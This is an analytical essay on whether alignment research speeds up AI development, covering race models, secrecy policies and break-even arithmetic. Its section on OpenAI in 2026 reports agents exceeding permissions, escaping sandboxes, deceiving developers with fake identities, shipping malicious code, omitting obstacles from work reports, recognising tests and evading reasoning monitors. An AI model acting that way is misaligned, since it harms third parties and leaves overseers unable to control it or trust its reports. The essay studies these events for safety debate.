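In the model, total risk can rise only if a safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. In the small example, it would rise if a lead of a given size were always worth the same, however advanced both companies were. Modeling Cooperation considers a net rise highly unlikely in practice. The group also notes that its model leaves out the possibility that safety research could help companies build better technology and so raise the limit. Companies would then offset some of the safety gain even at the limit, though probably less.

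Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a more detailed numerical model of a race between three companies. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research, while 5% goes to safety research. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Danger grows with capability and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. When the companies spend half their computing power on capability research, the race takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Gan took these two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they describe a scenario and aren't estimates of the real risk.

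The companies in Gan's model stop speeding up at the point where

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

$V$ is how much one more month of delay would lower the total hazard, which is the danger summed over the whole race. $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is what each loses by earning its money a month later, $\pi$ is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start helps a company win. With three companies, $r$ at 0.25%, $\pi$ at 0.5 and $\kappa$ at 0.075, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Companies that set their speed together would accept another month of delay for a reduction in total hazard of only 0.25%.

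If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But with less danger left, another month of delay would remove less of it, so the companies raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, they finish about five weeks sooner. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the safety gain.

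Companies that set their speed together would also go a little faster after such an improvement, but their risk would still fall, from 5.8% to 4.9%. So releasing sooner because AI has become safer isn't always a mistake. Better safety research can even slow the race. When Gan made safety research a quarter less productive than in the main scenario, the companies put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, because waiting gained them too little safety. At the main scenario's productivity, that share fell to 50%, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 89% to 75%.

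Gan's exact figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet, including a fixed share of computing power for safety, but they show that risk compensation can be partial or can reverse. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. If that is right, safety research that makes each step less dangerous could restart a race that companies had stopped out of fear.

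### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

In 2026 an advocate of more policy work argued that safety research could do harm by slowing down careful companies. Without regulation, companies can choose whether to adopt a new safeguard. Careful companies adopt it, run more tests, and lose time and computing power when a model fails them, while reckless companies skip it. Better models attract more investment and help build their successors, so a small lead grows, and eventually the most reckless company is in front. On this view, strong safety research with weak regulation is worse than weak safety research, because with weaker research the careful companies would stay close enough to lead sometimes.

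Here safety work slows the companies that adopt it, whereas Dai and the critics of RLHF say it speeds them up. Both claims can be true of different kinds of work, since RLHF improved products and a long series of extra tests improves nothing that customers see. A single safeguard is unlikely to do much harm both by speeding companies up and by slowing them down, so a critic has to say which harm they mean.

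The weakest step is the claim that careful companies fall behind. Its author has doubts about it and concedes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety. Caution can be expensive. Anthropic refused military work on safety grounds, and the US government designated it a supply chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products. But customers may prefer a company whose agents don't exceed their instructions.

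Race models give the argument some support. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when one developer can buy computing power more cheaply than its rivals. In their model, a developer with a large enough advantage can be safe and still win, while closely matched developers cut corners. When safety greatly reduces performance, helping the weaker developer catch up makes things worse. A safeguard that slowed a careful leader until its rivals caught up might similarly lead it to cut corners. But they also found that subsidising a developer only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often lowers safety, so speeding up careful companies isn't a reliable remedy.

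In Gan's model of three companies, if one cuts capability research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is only 27% of what the same limit on all three would achieve. How rivals respond depends on the size of the prize, and smaller cuts can lead them to speed up.

Uneven adoption would matter less if every company accepted the same safeguards. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so perhaps only the careful companies will follow it.

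### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's decisions are a fair test of these arguments because it has faced several visible problems in quick succession. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

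On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its next model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards before it releases a model with this ability, so the people who build those safeguards also influence the release date. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September.

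OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the company's most aligned. OpenAI built a new test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, to measure how often a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did. This is close to the sequence Dai described, in which a company sees a problem, fixes it and releases the model.

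The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then got a much less reassuring result in a different simulation. It found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than OpenAI's earlier models, according to Blaze Media's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, and it delivered malicious code to open-source projects almost five times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's test had covered one form of overreach, and the score of zero there didn't carry over to the institute's test. The institute's test was a simulation and may have been unusually likely to provoke these actions. But if one general tendency lay behind both forms of overreach, OpenAI had fixed only the form its own test detected.

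On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards. In The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI gave up the release during a fierce contest with Anthropic, so the commenters who doubted that companies ever wait were too pessimistic.

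According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was itself raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, the delay was only 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

On the same day, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is very similar to one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on the shelved GPT-6.1. But OpenAI evidently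 needed only to reduce the problem to a level it could tolerate before releasing, which takes less research than solving it. Jain has said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, which fits the safety-performance model better than Dai's picture of a company waiting for a solution.

The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 showed more signs than GPT-6 of recognising when it was in a test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that this makes tests more misleading, so similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises the test, it will show fewer problems even though its hidden ones may be growing. OpenAI disclosed these findings itself and still released the model, so publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that a developer will wait for a solution.

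OpenAI's September pause in training followed a similar course. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

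Faster security research could have shortened this pause by at most 11 days. It's harder to say how long the pause would have lasted if OpenAI hadn't found the fixes. The company might have waited for months or lowered its standards as Anthropic pulled ahead. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a fix has worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

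These events also support a commenter's point under Dai's post that a catastrophe could begin during testing or even training. The break-in at Hugging Face and the September escape both happened before any release. Delaying a model's release to customers does nothing about this danger if the company keeps using the model internally. The September pause was more relevant because it covered training and internal use.

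OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position because of the delays, although the uneven-adoption argument predicts that it would. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were nearly tied on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But delays of a few weeks are a weak test of an argument about advantages that build up over years.

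### Research that gives people reasons to slow down

Alignment research includes both detecting and correcting misbehaviour. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, detection delayed the release and correction shortened the delay. Without alignment tests, OpenAI would presumably have released the model in October with its faults. With the tests but no way to improve the model's behaviour, it might have waited well beyond November. So alignment research as a whole probably delayed this release.

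Exposing misbehaviour can also affect what governments and rival companies do. By the end of September the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review of its models' activity since July. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development, after reporting a series of security incidents.

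It's hard to know how much credit research deserves for this. A break-in at a real company is alarming even without alignment research. Investigations and tests can show that an incident was part of a pattern, which makes the incident harder for a company to dismiss. But the response so far has been mild. Gan points out that the White House accord covers safety controls but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

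One commenter on Dai's post asked for an example of an alignment problem that once seemed like navel-gazing and is now obviously important. AI agents that exceed their instructions are a plausible example. Some safety researchers expect most problems to become obvious in this way as AI improves, and think the best use of their time is to have solutions ready. Dai is more pessimistic, at least about philosophical problems. Some technical problems may also stay hidden, because models are getting better at recognising tests.

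Dai also warns campaigners against relying on a single visible danger. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concentrates too much on misaligned AI taking over. If someone announces a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers will see no reason to keep holding back, even though other serious problems remain.

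## Can alignment research be done without speeding up AI?

If researchers can avoid speeding up AI without sacrificing much, the case against alignment research is much weaker. They could choose topics that don't make models more capable, keep their results private, or do the research without turning it into a product.

### Choosing topics

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, ask safety researchers to measure how much a method improves the safety property they care about and whether it also raises general capabilities, using standard measures such as accuracy at labelling photographs or scores in Atari games. They say researchers should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and the more cautious should avoid general capability gains altogether. They reason that safety work ought to make AI safer than it would have become by default.

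They apply this to anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Image classifiers that are more accurate also tend to be better at this. Suppose that classifiers with 75% accuracy typically catch 80% of anomalies, and those with 80% accuracy catch 84% (these figures are invented). A researcher who reaches 84% by raising accuracy to 80% has added nothing that ordinary progress wouldn't have brought, but one who gets there with accuracy still at 75% has contributed to safety.

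Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Six of its fifteen questions are about spillover. The first two ask for written answers and the rest are boxes to tick:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- How might it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks?
- Does it advance tasks that people usually count as capabilities research?
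- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions?
- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does it advance safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities?

They filled it in for several existing papers. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, does well on spillover because it makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and considerably more expensive to train. But they also note that, for these reasons, most image classifiers in use aren't trained this way, which means a method can avoid spillover because few people want to use it.

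Another example is Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that Hendrycks, Mazeika and others built to test whether AI agents behave morally. When asked how the project might speed up AI, they disclosed that they had modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 could generate text faster. They called this a minor part of the work, since similar tools already existed, and left the relevant box empty. That seems fair, but researchers who fill in the form are judging how much their own work speeds up AI, and they have an obvious interest in the answer.

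RLHF is a harder case. It would clearly fail the question about general goals, which lists helpfulness and clear instructions. Hendrycks and Mazeika give learning from users' preferences as an example of a safety goal that raises capabilities, because users prefer smarter models. But RLHF could pass the measurement they recommend, since it barely changed GPT-4's exam scores. Someone relying on test scores alone might therefore have approved RLHF, the method that critics of alignment research complain about most.

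Christiano argues that safety research which solves real problems nearly always makes AI products more valuable. Companies hold back from using models that are unreliable or confidently state falsehoods, so research on robustness and honesty has commercial effects. He thinks avoiding all safety work with commercial effects would be a bad idea, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety only to delay adoption slightly.

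A defender of the checklist replied that making a product more valuable is different from making a model generally more capable. Under this narrower definition of capabilities, most research on robustness and honesty does little to advance them. He accepted that safer systems are more likely to reach the market, but thought this speeds up AI far less than direct capabilities work does. He also warned that people worried about every possible acceleration would have to stop discussing AI risk, since that also draws attention to AI.

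This makes the rule much easier to follow than Christiano suggests, but also less useful against the critics' main complaint. ChatGPT mattered largely because it was a product people wanted. The defender himself blamed InstructGPT for bringing ChatGPT forward and sending billions of dollars into AI, the kind of commercial effect that his definition leaves out.

Christiano also estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Moving another 10% of people into capabilities work would speed it up by perhaps 3%. Over ten years, a 1% speedup shortens the time by about five weeks. He called this a rough argument from general principles. Its weakness, as with his estimate for RLHF, is that a small group may do much more than its share when few people work at the frontier.

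They also disagreed about how to make decisions. Christiano wants researchers to weigh safety progress against lost time, while the defender thinks competition and motivated reasoning will corrupt that calculation, so it's safer to aim for minimal spillover. But Christiano is sympathetic to a narrower rule, that safety researchers shouldn't build larger models just to study their problems sooner. They can work at the current scale until somebody else builds larger ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika say much the same. Following this rule loses very little, since most of the easy discoveries about a new model can still be made a year later.

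### Keeping results private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried secrecy. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit. MIRI was trying to resolve basic confusions about how to describe an AI's reasoning and goals, and it thought nobody could predict what a real insight there would lead to.

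MIRI gave two analogies for how alignment theory might turn out. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for every result, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but never faster. If alignment theory were like that, MIRI would want everyone to have it. Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, although you can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. If alignment theory were like that, publishing it could speed up AI years later in ways its discoverers hadn't foreseen.

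The policy was also meant to help the researchers think. Some had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. MIRI expected secrecy to speed up its research overall, despite the drawbacks it listed: trouble raising money and attracting and assessing recruits, less help to researchers elsewhere, less feedback from them, and the effort of keeping secrets.

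Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's decision to keep its research private by default was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that its main secret project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, who led MIRI, didn't know whether to blame its execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still private by default.

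Outsiders learned very little from this. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some research areas nobody knows what MIRI tried, what failed, or how. Another group could spend years repeating the same mistake. Blaming secrecy for the failure would be unfair, because ambitious theory often fails in public too, but outside feedback might have exposed the problem sooner.

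Money was less of a problem than MIRI had feared. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, gave it $4.38 million in 2020. But MIRI scaled back its ambitions for alignment research over the next two years, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says that in 2023 it turned mainly to policy and communications, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

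Conjecture, the London company that warned that small accelerations add up, wrote more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covers information that could speed up AI. Staff mark each project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and any new project that might conceivably lead to capability progress should start as secret. To make private work public, everyone on the project must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including the company's leaders, loses their job.

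The policy covers published techniques as well as new discoveries. For example, staff shouldn't let outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in a published way to train networks faster, because that would draw attention to it. This makes sense given that ChatGPT had its effect partly by showing people what was already possible.

Conjecture supported its rules with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. With five people, it is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. The calculation treats leaks as independent, but it's a good reason to keep the lists short.

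Sharing ideas with only a short list of people limits their usefulness, though. Conjecture itself wrote that 99% of ideas are useful for prompting other people's thinking rather than as solutions, and that all their value comes from sharing them. One reader also pointed out that the policy sets out a procedure but doesn't really explain how to recognise a dangerous idea, leaving that to project leaders and a coordinator. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, but outsiders can't easily judge how well it worked because they wouldn't see the ideas Conjecture withheld.

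### The argument over interpretability

In April 2023, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* by Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a milder policy for interpretability. Researchers would publish most work widely, but first show a few trusted people any work with high potential to advance capabilities. The riskiest work is basic insight into how networks function, because it can change how people design or train models. There is very little risk in publishing another example of a known mechanism.

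They warned that a record of harmless publications is weak evidence that a major one would be harmless, because most findings hardly matter and a few matter enormously. They also expected interpretability tools to help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much they help alignment, so the field's small contribution to capabilities might mean only that its tools weren't good yet.

Lucius Bushnaq, one of several researchers they consulted, took this furthest. He thought alignment might require understanding networks well enough to write a model about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it, and that anyone who understood them that well could probably also make them far more capable. He wanted the field to establish norms of secrecy before it needed them. A commenter on the post compared neural networks to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into one branch for reactors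 and another for bombs.

If that's right, a checklist works for minor results but not for the most important ones. A researcher could avoid spillover by staying away from deep questions, but alignment may depend on them.

Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper both thought the choice of topic mattered more than the decision to publish. If a result would be too dangerous to release, they thought, it would usually have been better to work on something else. Nanda was more concerned about paralysis, since newcomers tend to worry far too much about harm from their first projects. Others thought publishing was clearly worth it because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities.

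The best argument against secrecy comes from the forum writer 1a3orn. Interpretability produces tools as well as theories, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, report problems and fix them, as happened with cars and with the software libraries for training networks. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead if it meant everyone could look inside their models. That seems a good trade if the tools work, but a poor one if developers use them mainly to build better products.

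Open publication has largely prevailed over secrecy, at least for broad discussions of the field's problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, and Nanda, Casper and Bushnaq are among them. Publishing a list of unsolved problems is much less risky than publishing a solution, so Bushnaq's participation is consistent with his earlier call for secrecy. Researchers will face a harder decision about publishing when somebody solves one of the important problems.

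### Doing the research without the launch

Christiano thought critics should object to companies deliberately generating hype, not to the safety research that makes their products viable. He gave Anthropic as an example of good behaviour. It had trained a chatbot very similar to ChatGPT well before ChatGPT came out, and used it for research without attracting much attention. He said this was deliberate, even though Anthropic believed that demonstrations would help it raise money.

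This is good evidence that RLHF alone didn't cause the boom, since two companies had the method and only one set off a race. But Anthropic had held back only the product. In 2022 it published a paper explaining how to train a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback, and Hendrycks and Mazeika cite that paper among their examples of preference learning that can make models more generally capable.

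One company's restraint can prevent a launch only if every other company with the method also holds back. Suppose four companies have the same method, and each independently has an 80% chance of not launching within a year. The chance that none of them launches is $0.8^4$, or about 41%, and each additional company that learns the method lowers it further. The launch did most of the immediate damage, but research that spreads the method makes a launch more likely.

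Anthropic released Claude to customers in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4 and about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Holding Claude back until then probably gave the world a little extra time, but Anthropic still joined the race, and its models now rival OpenAI's. Claude probably wouldn't have become so successful if Anthropic had kept its research and products permanently separate. A company that funds alignment research through sales has a strong reason to use the results in its products, stronger than a university or charity would have.

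### What developers and funders check now

AI companies check much more carefully whether a safety method makes a model less capable than whether it makes one more capable. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with automated researchers, the team rejected methods that clearly lowered general ability but had no rule against methods that raised it. Anthropic also released the software for anyone to use. Checking only for losses suits a company worried about an alignment tax, but it would fail the second of Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements because nobody was checking for spillover.

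OpenAI's release rules and the UK AI Security Institute's tests apply to finished models. The rules, the tests and the White House accord don't involve estimating whether a safety paper will help a competitor build its next model.

Funders are in a better position to ask, because they see a project before the work is done. They could make the two measurements a condition of a grant, and this would add little work to research that already involves training models. Theoretical research is harder to check this way, since there may be nothing to measure. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI shows that a funder can pay for research it doesn't expect to see published, but the funder is then one of the few outsiders who can check whether the secrecy is worth it.

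## When is safer but sooner a good trade?

Researchers can reduce spillover, but few can do useful work on real AI systems without causing some. They often defend a project by saying it helps safety more than it helps capabilities. To judge that defence, we need a way to compare the safety research gained with the time lost.

### Protection before danger

The defence borrows from differential technological development, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2002. In *Existential Risks*, he argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore called for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous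 ones. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom's main concern was the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted defences against self-replicating nanomachines to be in place before many groups could build the machines. He regarded progress that helps attack and defence equally as roughly neutral for security, but that doesn't mean a project is good whenever it helps safety more than capabilities. Research that advances defence twice as much as attack does little good if the defences are only nine-tenths finished when the machines arrive.

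Thinking about the order in which technologies arrive led Bostrom, in the same paper, to want superintelligence early, because it would help against other dangers such as nanotechnology and because people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. Differential technological development has since become a common argument for slowing the riskier parts of AI and biotechnology, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues have developed it for researchers and policymakers in general. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) goes further and suggests redefining the alignment problem as getting a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, to favour this kind of development.

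### Counting researcher-years

The simplest way to compare safety with time is to assume that only the total amount of safety research before dangerous AI arrives matters. Suppose a project adds $r$ researcher-years of safety work and brings dangerous AI forward by $d$ years, while the rest of the field does $F$ researcher-years of safety work every year. The field then loses $F \times d$ researcher-years, so the project helps when

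$$r > F d$$

If five people work on a project for two years, $r$ is 10. In a field of 1,000 researchers, the project breaks even if it brings dangerous AI forward by 10/1,000 of a year, or 3.65 days. If the speedup is longer, the rest of the field loses more work than the project added.

But the lost days are the last ones before dangerous AI arrives, when a growing field is largest. If the field has 10,000 researchers by then, the same project breaks even when it hastens that arrival by 10/10,000 of a year, or about nine hours.

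These are averages, and a project's effect on the date may be uneven. If a project has a 1% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by a year and no effect otherwise, its expected speedup is also 3.65 days. That would be barely acceptable with 1,000 researchers at the end and a bad trade with 10,000. Either way, the project's own researchers would almost certainly see no harm from it.

We can learn very little from a favourable ratio until we know the size of the field, both now and later. Suppose a project moves safety research ahead by two months and brings dangerous AI forward by one. If the field has 1,000 researchers today and 10,000 when dangerous AI arrives, the project gains 167 researcher-years of safety work and loses 833.

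The opposite can also happen. One forum writer's rough guess was that 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on advancing AI. Suppose a project adds ten researcher-years of safety work and, as a by-product, ten of ordinary capabilities work. With 30,000 people working on capabilities, the by-product brings dangerous AI forward by about three hours. The project would break even at about nine hours, even with 10,000 safety researchers at the end. An ordinary project easily does better than break even because it adds so little to such a large capabilities effort. The projects to worry about are those with far larger effects than usual on capabilities or investment, as critics believe RLHF had.

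We can apply the same test to RLHF. If Christiano's early work brought dangerous AI forward by the few days he guessed, say four, a field of 1,000 researchers lost 11 researcher-years and a field of 10,000 lost 110. Four years of pioneering work were plausibly worth 11 researcher-years of average safety research, but 110 is more debatable. If the work instead brought dangerous AI forward by Habryka's four to eight weeks, RLHF would have to be worth roughly 770 to 1,530 researcher-years to make up for the loss in the larger field. Someone who thinks RLHF was a necessary step towards every later method of supervising AI might accept such a figure, but someone who expects it to fail on very capable systems won't.

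The test is much easier for safety research as a whole to pass. By Christiano's estimate, even a large safety field that ignored spillover would shorten a ten-year timeline by at most about five weeks. If the number of safety researchers stayed constant, they would lose about 1% of their total work. If it doubled every two years, they would lose about 3.5%, because the last five weeks would be the busiest. Anyone who thinks such a field does more harm than good has to reject Christiano's estimate or deny that only the total amount of safety work matters.

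### Work that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute during its years of secrecy, says in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that he sometimes hears researchers argue that their work advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most such work does more harm than good, because some research is serial, meaning it needs calendar time however many people work on it, while parallel research can be split among many people.

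To illustrate this, Soares supposes that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (He thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years fall into four chunks that four people can work on at the same time, but each chunk takes at least 25 years because its work must be done in sequence.

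Now suppose dangerous AI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings dangerous AI forward by two years. That leaves 24 years, so none of the four serial chunks will be finished. If we only counted researcher-years, the project would look excellent, because a field of 300 people would lose 600 researcher-years and gain 900.

Soares describes the serial work as mostly theoretical, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He compares it to general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have reached without working on it for years. He also thinks technical fields often develop around subtly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns enough to see the problem while still young enough to find another way of looking at it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, no number of researchers could complete it in five years. Observing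 how current models behave is much more parallel, because many people can do it at once.

The example depends heavily on when dangerous AI would arrive, however. If it were 30 years away, losing two years would not matter, because 28 years is still enough for the serial work. If it were 20 years away, nobody would finish the serial work either way. Since we don't know the date, suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chance of having more than 25 years is then 62.5%, and a two-year speedup lowers it to 57.5%. A four-day speedup lowers it by less than 0.03 percentage points.

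This weakens the objection as an argument against small spillovers. If dangerous AI will probably arrive within ten years, saving a few days achieves almost nothing for a 25-year research programme, which would need a delay of decades. Soares does not expect people to have decades, but he thinks the futures that go well are mostly ones in which they have more time than he expects.

Most research is probably somewhere between fully parallel and fully serial. One way to represent this is to suppose that a field's output grows with its size raised to some power $a$. If $a$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output, and if $a$ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41%. For a small project in a field of constant size, the break-even condition becomes

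$$d < \frac{a\,r}{F}$$

A project that adds ten researcher-years to a field of 1,000 researchers breaks even if it hastens dangerous AI by 3.65 days when $a$ is 1, 1.8 days when $a$ is 0.5, and about nine hours when $a$ is 0.1. If research is fully serial, $a$ is 0 and even an hour's speedup is too much. The harder it is to divide safety research among people, the less an extra project adds compared with the loss from each day of speedup.

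One commenter on Soares's post objected that his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up a lot when more people work on it, as in wartime. Someone replied that engineering comes after people have worked out what to build, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage. Once it does, many engineers could help with the rest.

Both seem partly right. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, AI agents proposed about 1,600 methods for fixing ten failures, which is highly parallel work. But people had already identified those failures and built tests for them. Discovering an unknown failure, or deciding what a test should measure, may take much longer and benefit less from more researchers.

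It's also hard to know in advance which work is serial. The commenter who mentioned wartime engineering also pointed out that we may learn this only by doing parallel work. Interpretability probably involves both kinds of work. Many people can examine different pieces of a model at once, but somebody first had to work out how to interpret a transformer.

The distinction between serial and parallel work applies to capabilities too. If dangerous AI also depends on some serial work, speeding up the parallel work hardly changes when it arrives. The commenter who raised this suspected Soares would reply that little serial capabilities research remains. But companies also have to build chips and data centres, which takes calendar time. If construction is the bottleneck, a method that saves engineers some work won't change the date much, while a product that leads companies to start building a year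 earlier could change it a lot. On this view, ChatGPT did more to hasten dangerous AI than any purely technical contribution by alignment researchers.

Soares doesn't oppose alignment research in general. He thinks that if humanity's future goes well, major progress in alignment will most likely be the reason. He is more positive about theoretical research that might advance capabilities, because it contributes to the serial part, other AI researchers pay little attention to it, and the people doing it don't publish record-breaking results. But he thinks unusual ideas are less likely to hasten dangerous AI but could hasten it by more, since it might otherwise be a long time before anyone had them. He therefore wants theorists to be careful about publishing too.

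### Waiting for something dangerous to study

Some defenders accept that time matters but think time now is worth much less than time later, because researchers will learn the most from systems that are nearly dangerous. Kaj Sotala takes this further in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn't discussed more*. He stopped studying AI strategy because he couldn't tell whether any of his assumptions would hold for the AI that people eventually built. Research on language models, for example, had to wait until they existed. He noticed that InstructGPT confidently made up answers when it lacked the information, which gave researchers a concrete example of something like deception.

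Sotala therefore thinks earlier capabilities research may be good for alignment. Like Christiano, he worries that a delay would end in a sudden burst of progress, leaving little time to learn from the new systems.

The best reply in the comments is that the trade works only if earlier capabilities research makes progress more gradual. If it just moves everything forward by some number of years, the effect is the same as having all alignment researchers hibernate for that long and then resume work. They get just as long to study nearly dangerous systems, but they lose the work they would have done in the meantime.

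Another commenter compared two cases. In the first, researchers have ten years but spend only the last two with the kind of AI that will become dangerous. In the second, they have six years and spend all of them with it. Suppose a year with this kind of AI is worth $m$ years without it. The first case is then worth $8 + 2m$ and the second $6m$, so they are equal when $m$ is 2. If $m$ is 3, the totals are 14 and 18, so researchers do better with the shorter time.

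So it can be good for dangerous AI to arrive four years sooner, but in this example the useful period also grows from two years to six. If capabilities research brought everything forward by four years and left the useful period at two, the total would be $4 + 2m$, which is always worse than $8 + 2m$.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the view that late safety work is worth most. Bostrom expects only moderate progress on safety before AI reaches human level, because researchers have to work without the systems that matter most. Once a developer has such a system but hasn't deployed it, researchers can test it and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress at this stage for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about another year. After that, he expects progress to return to roughly its earlier rate for several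 years before becoming very slow.

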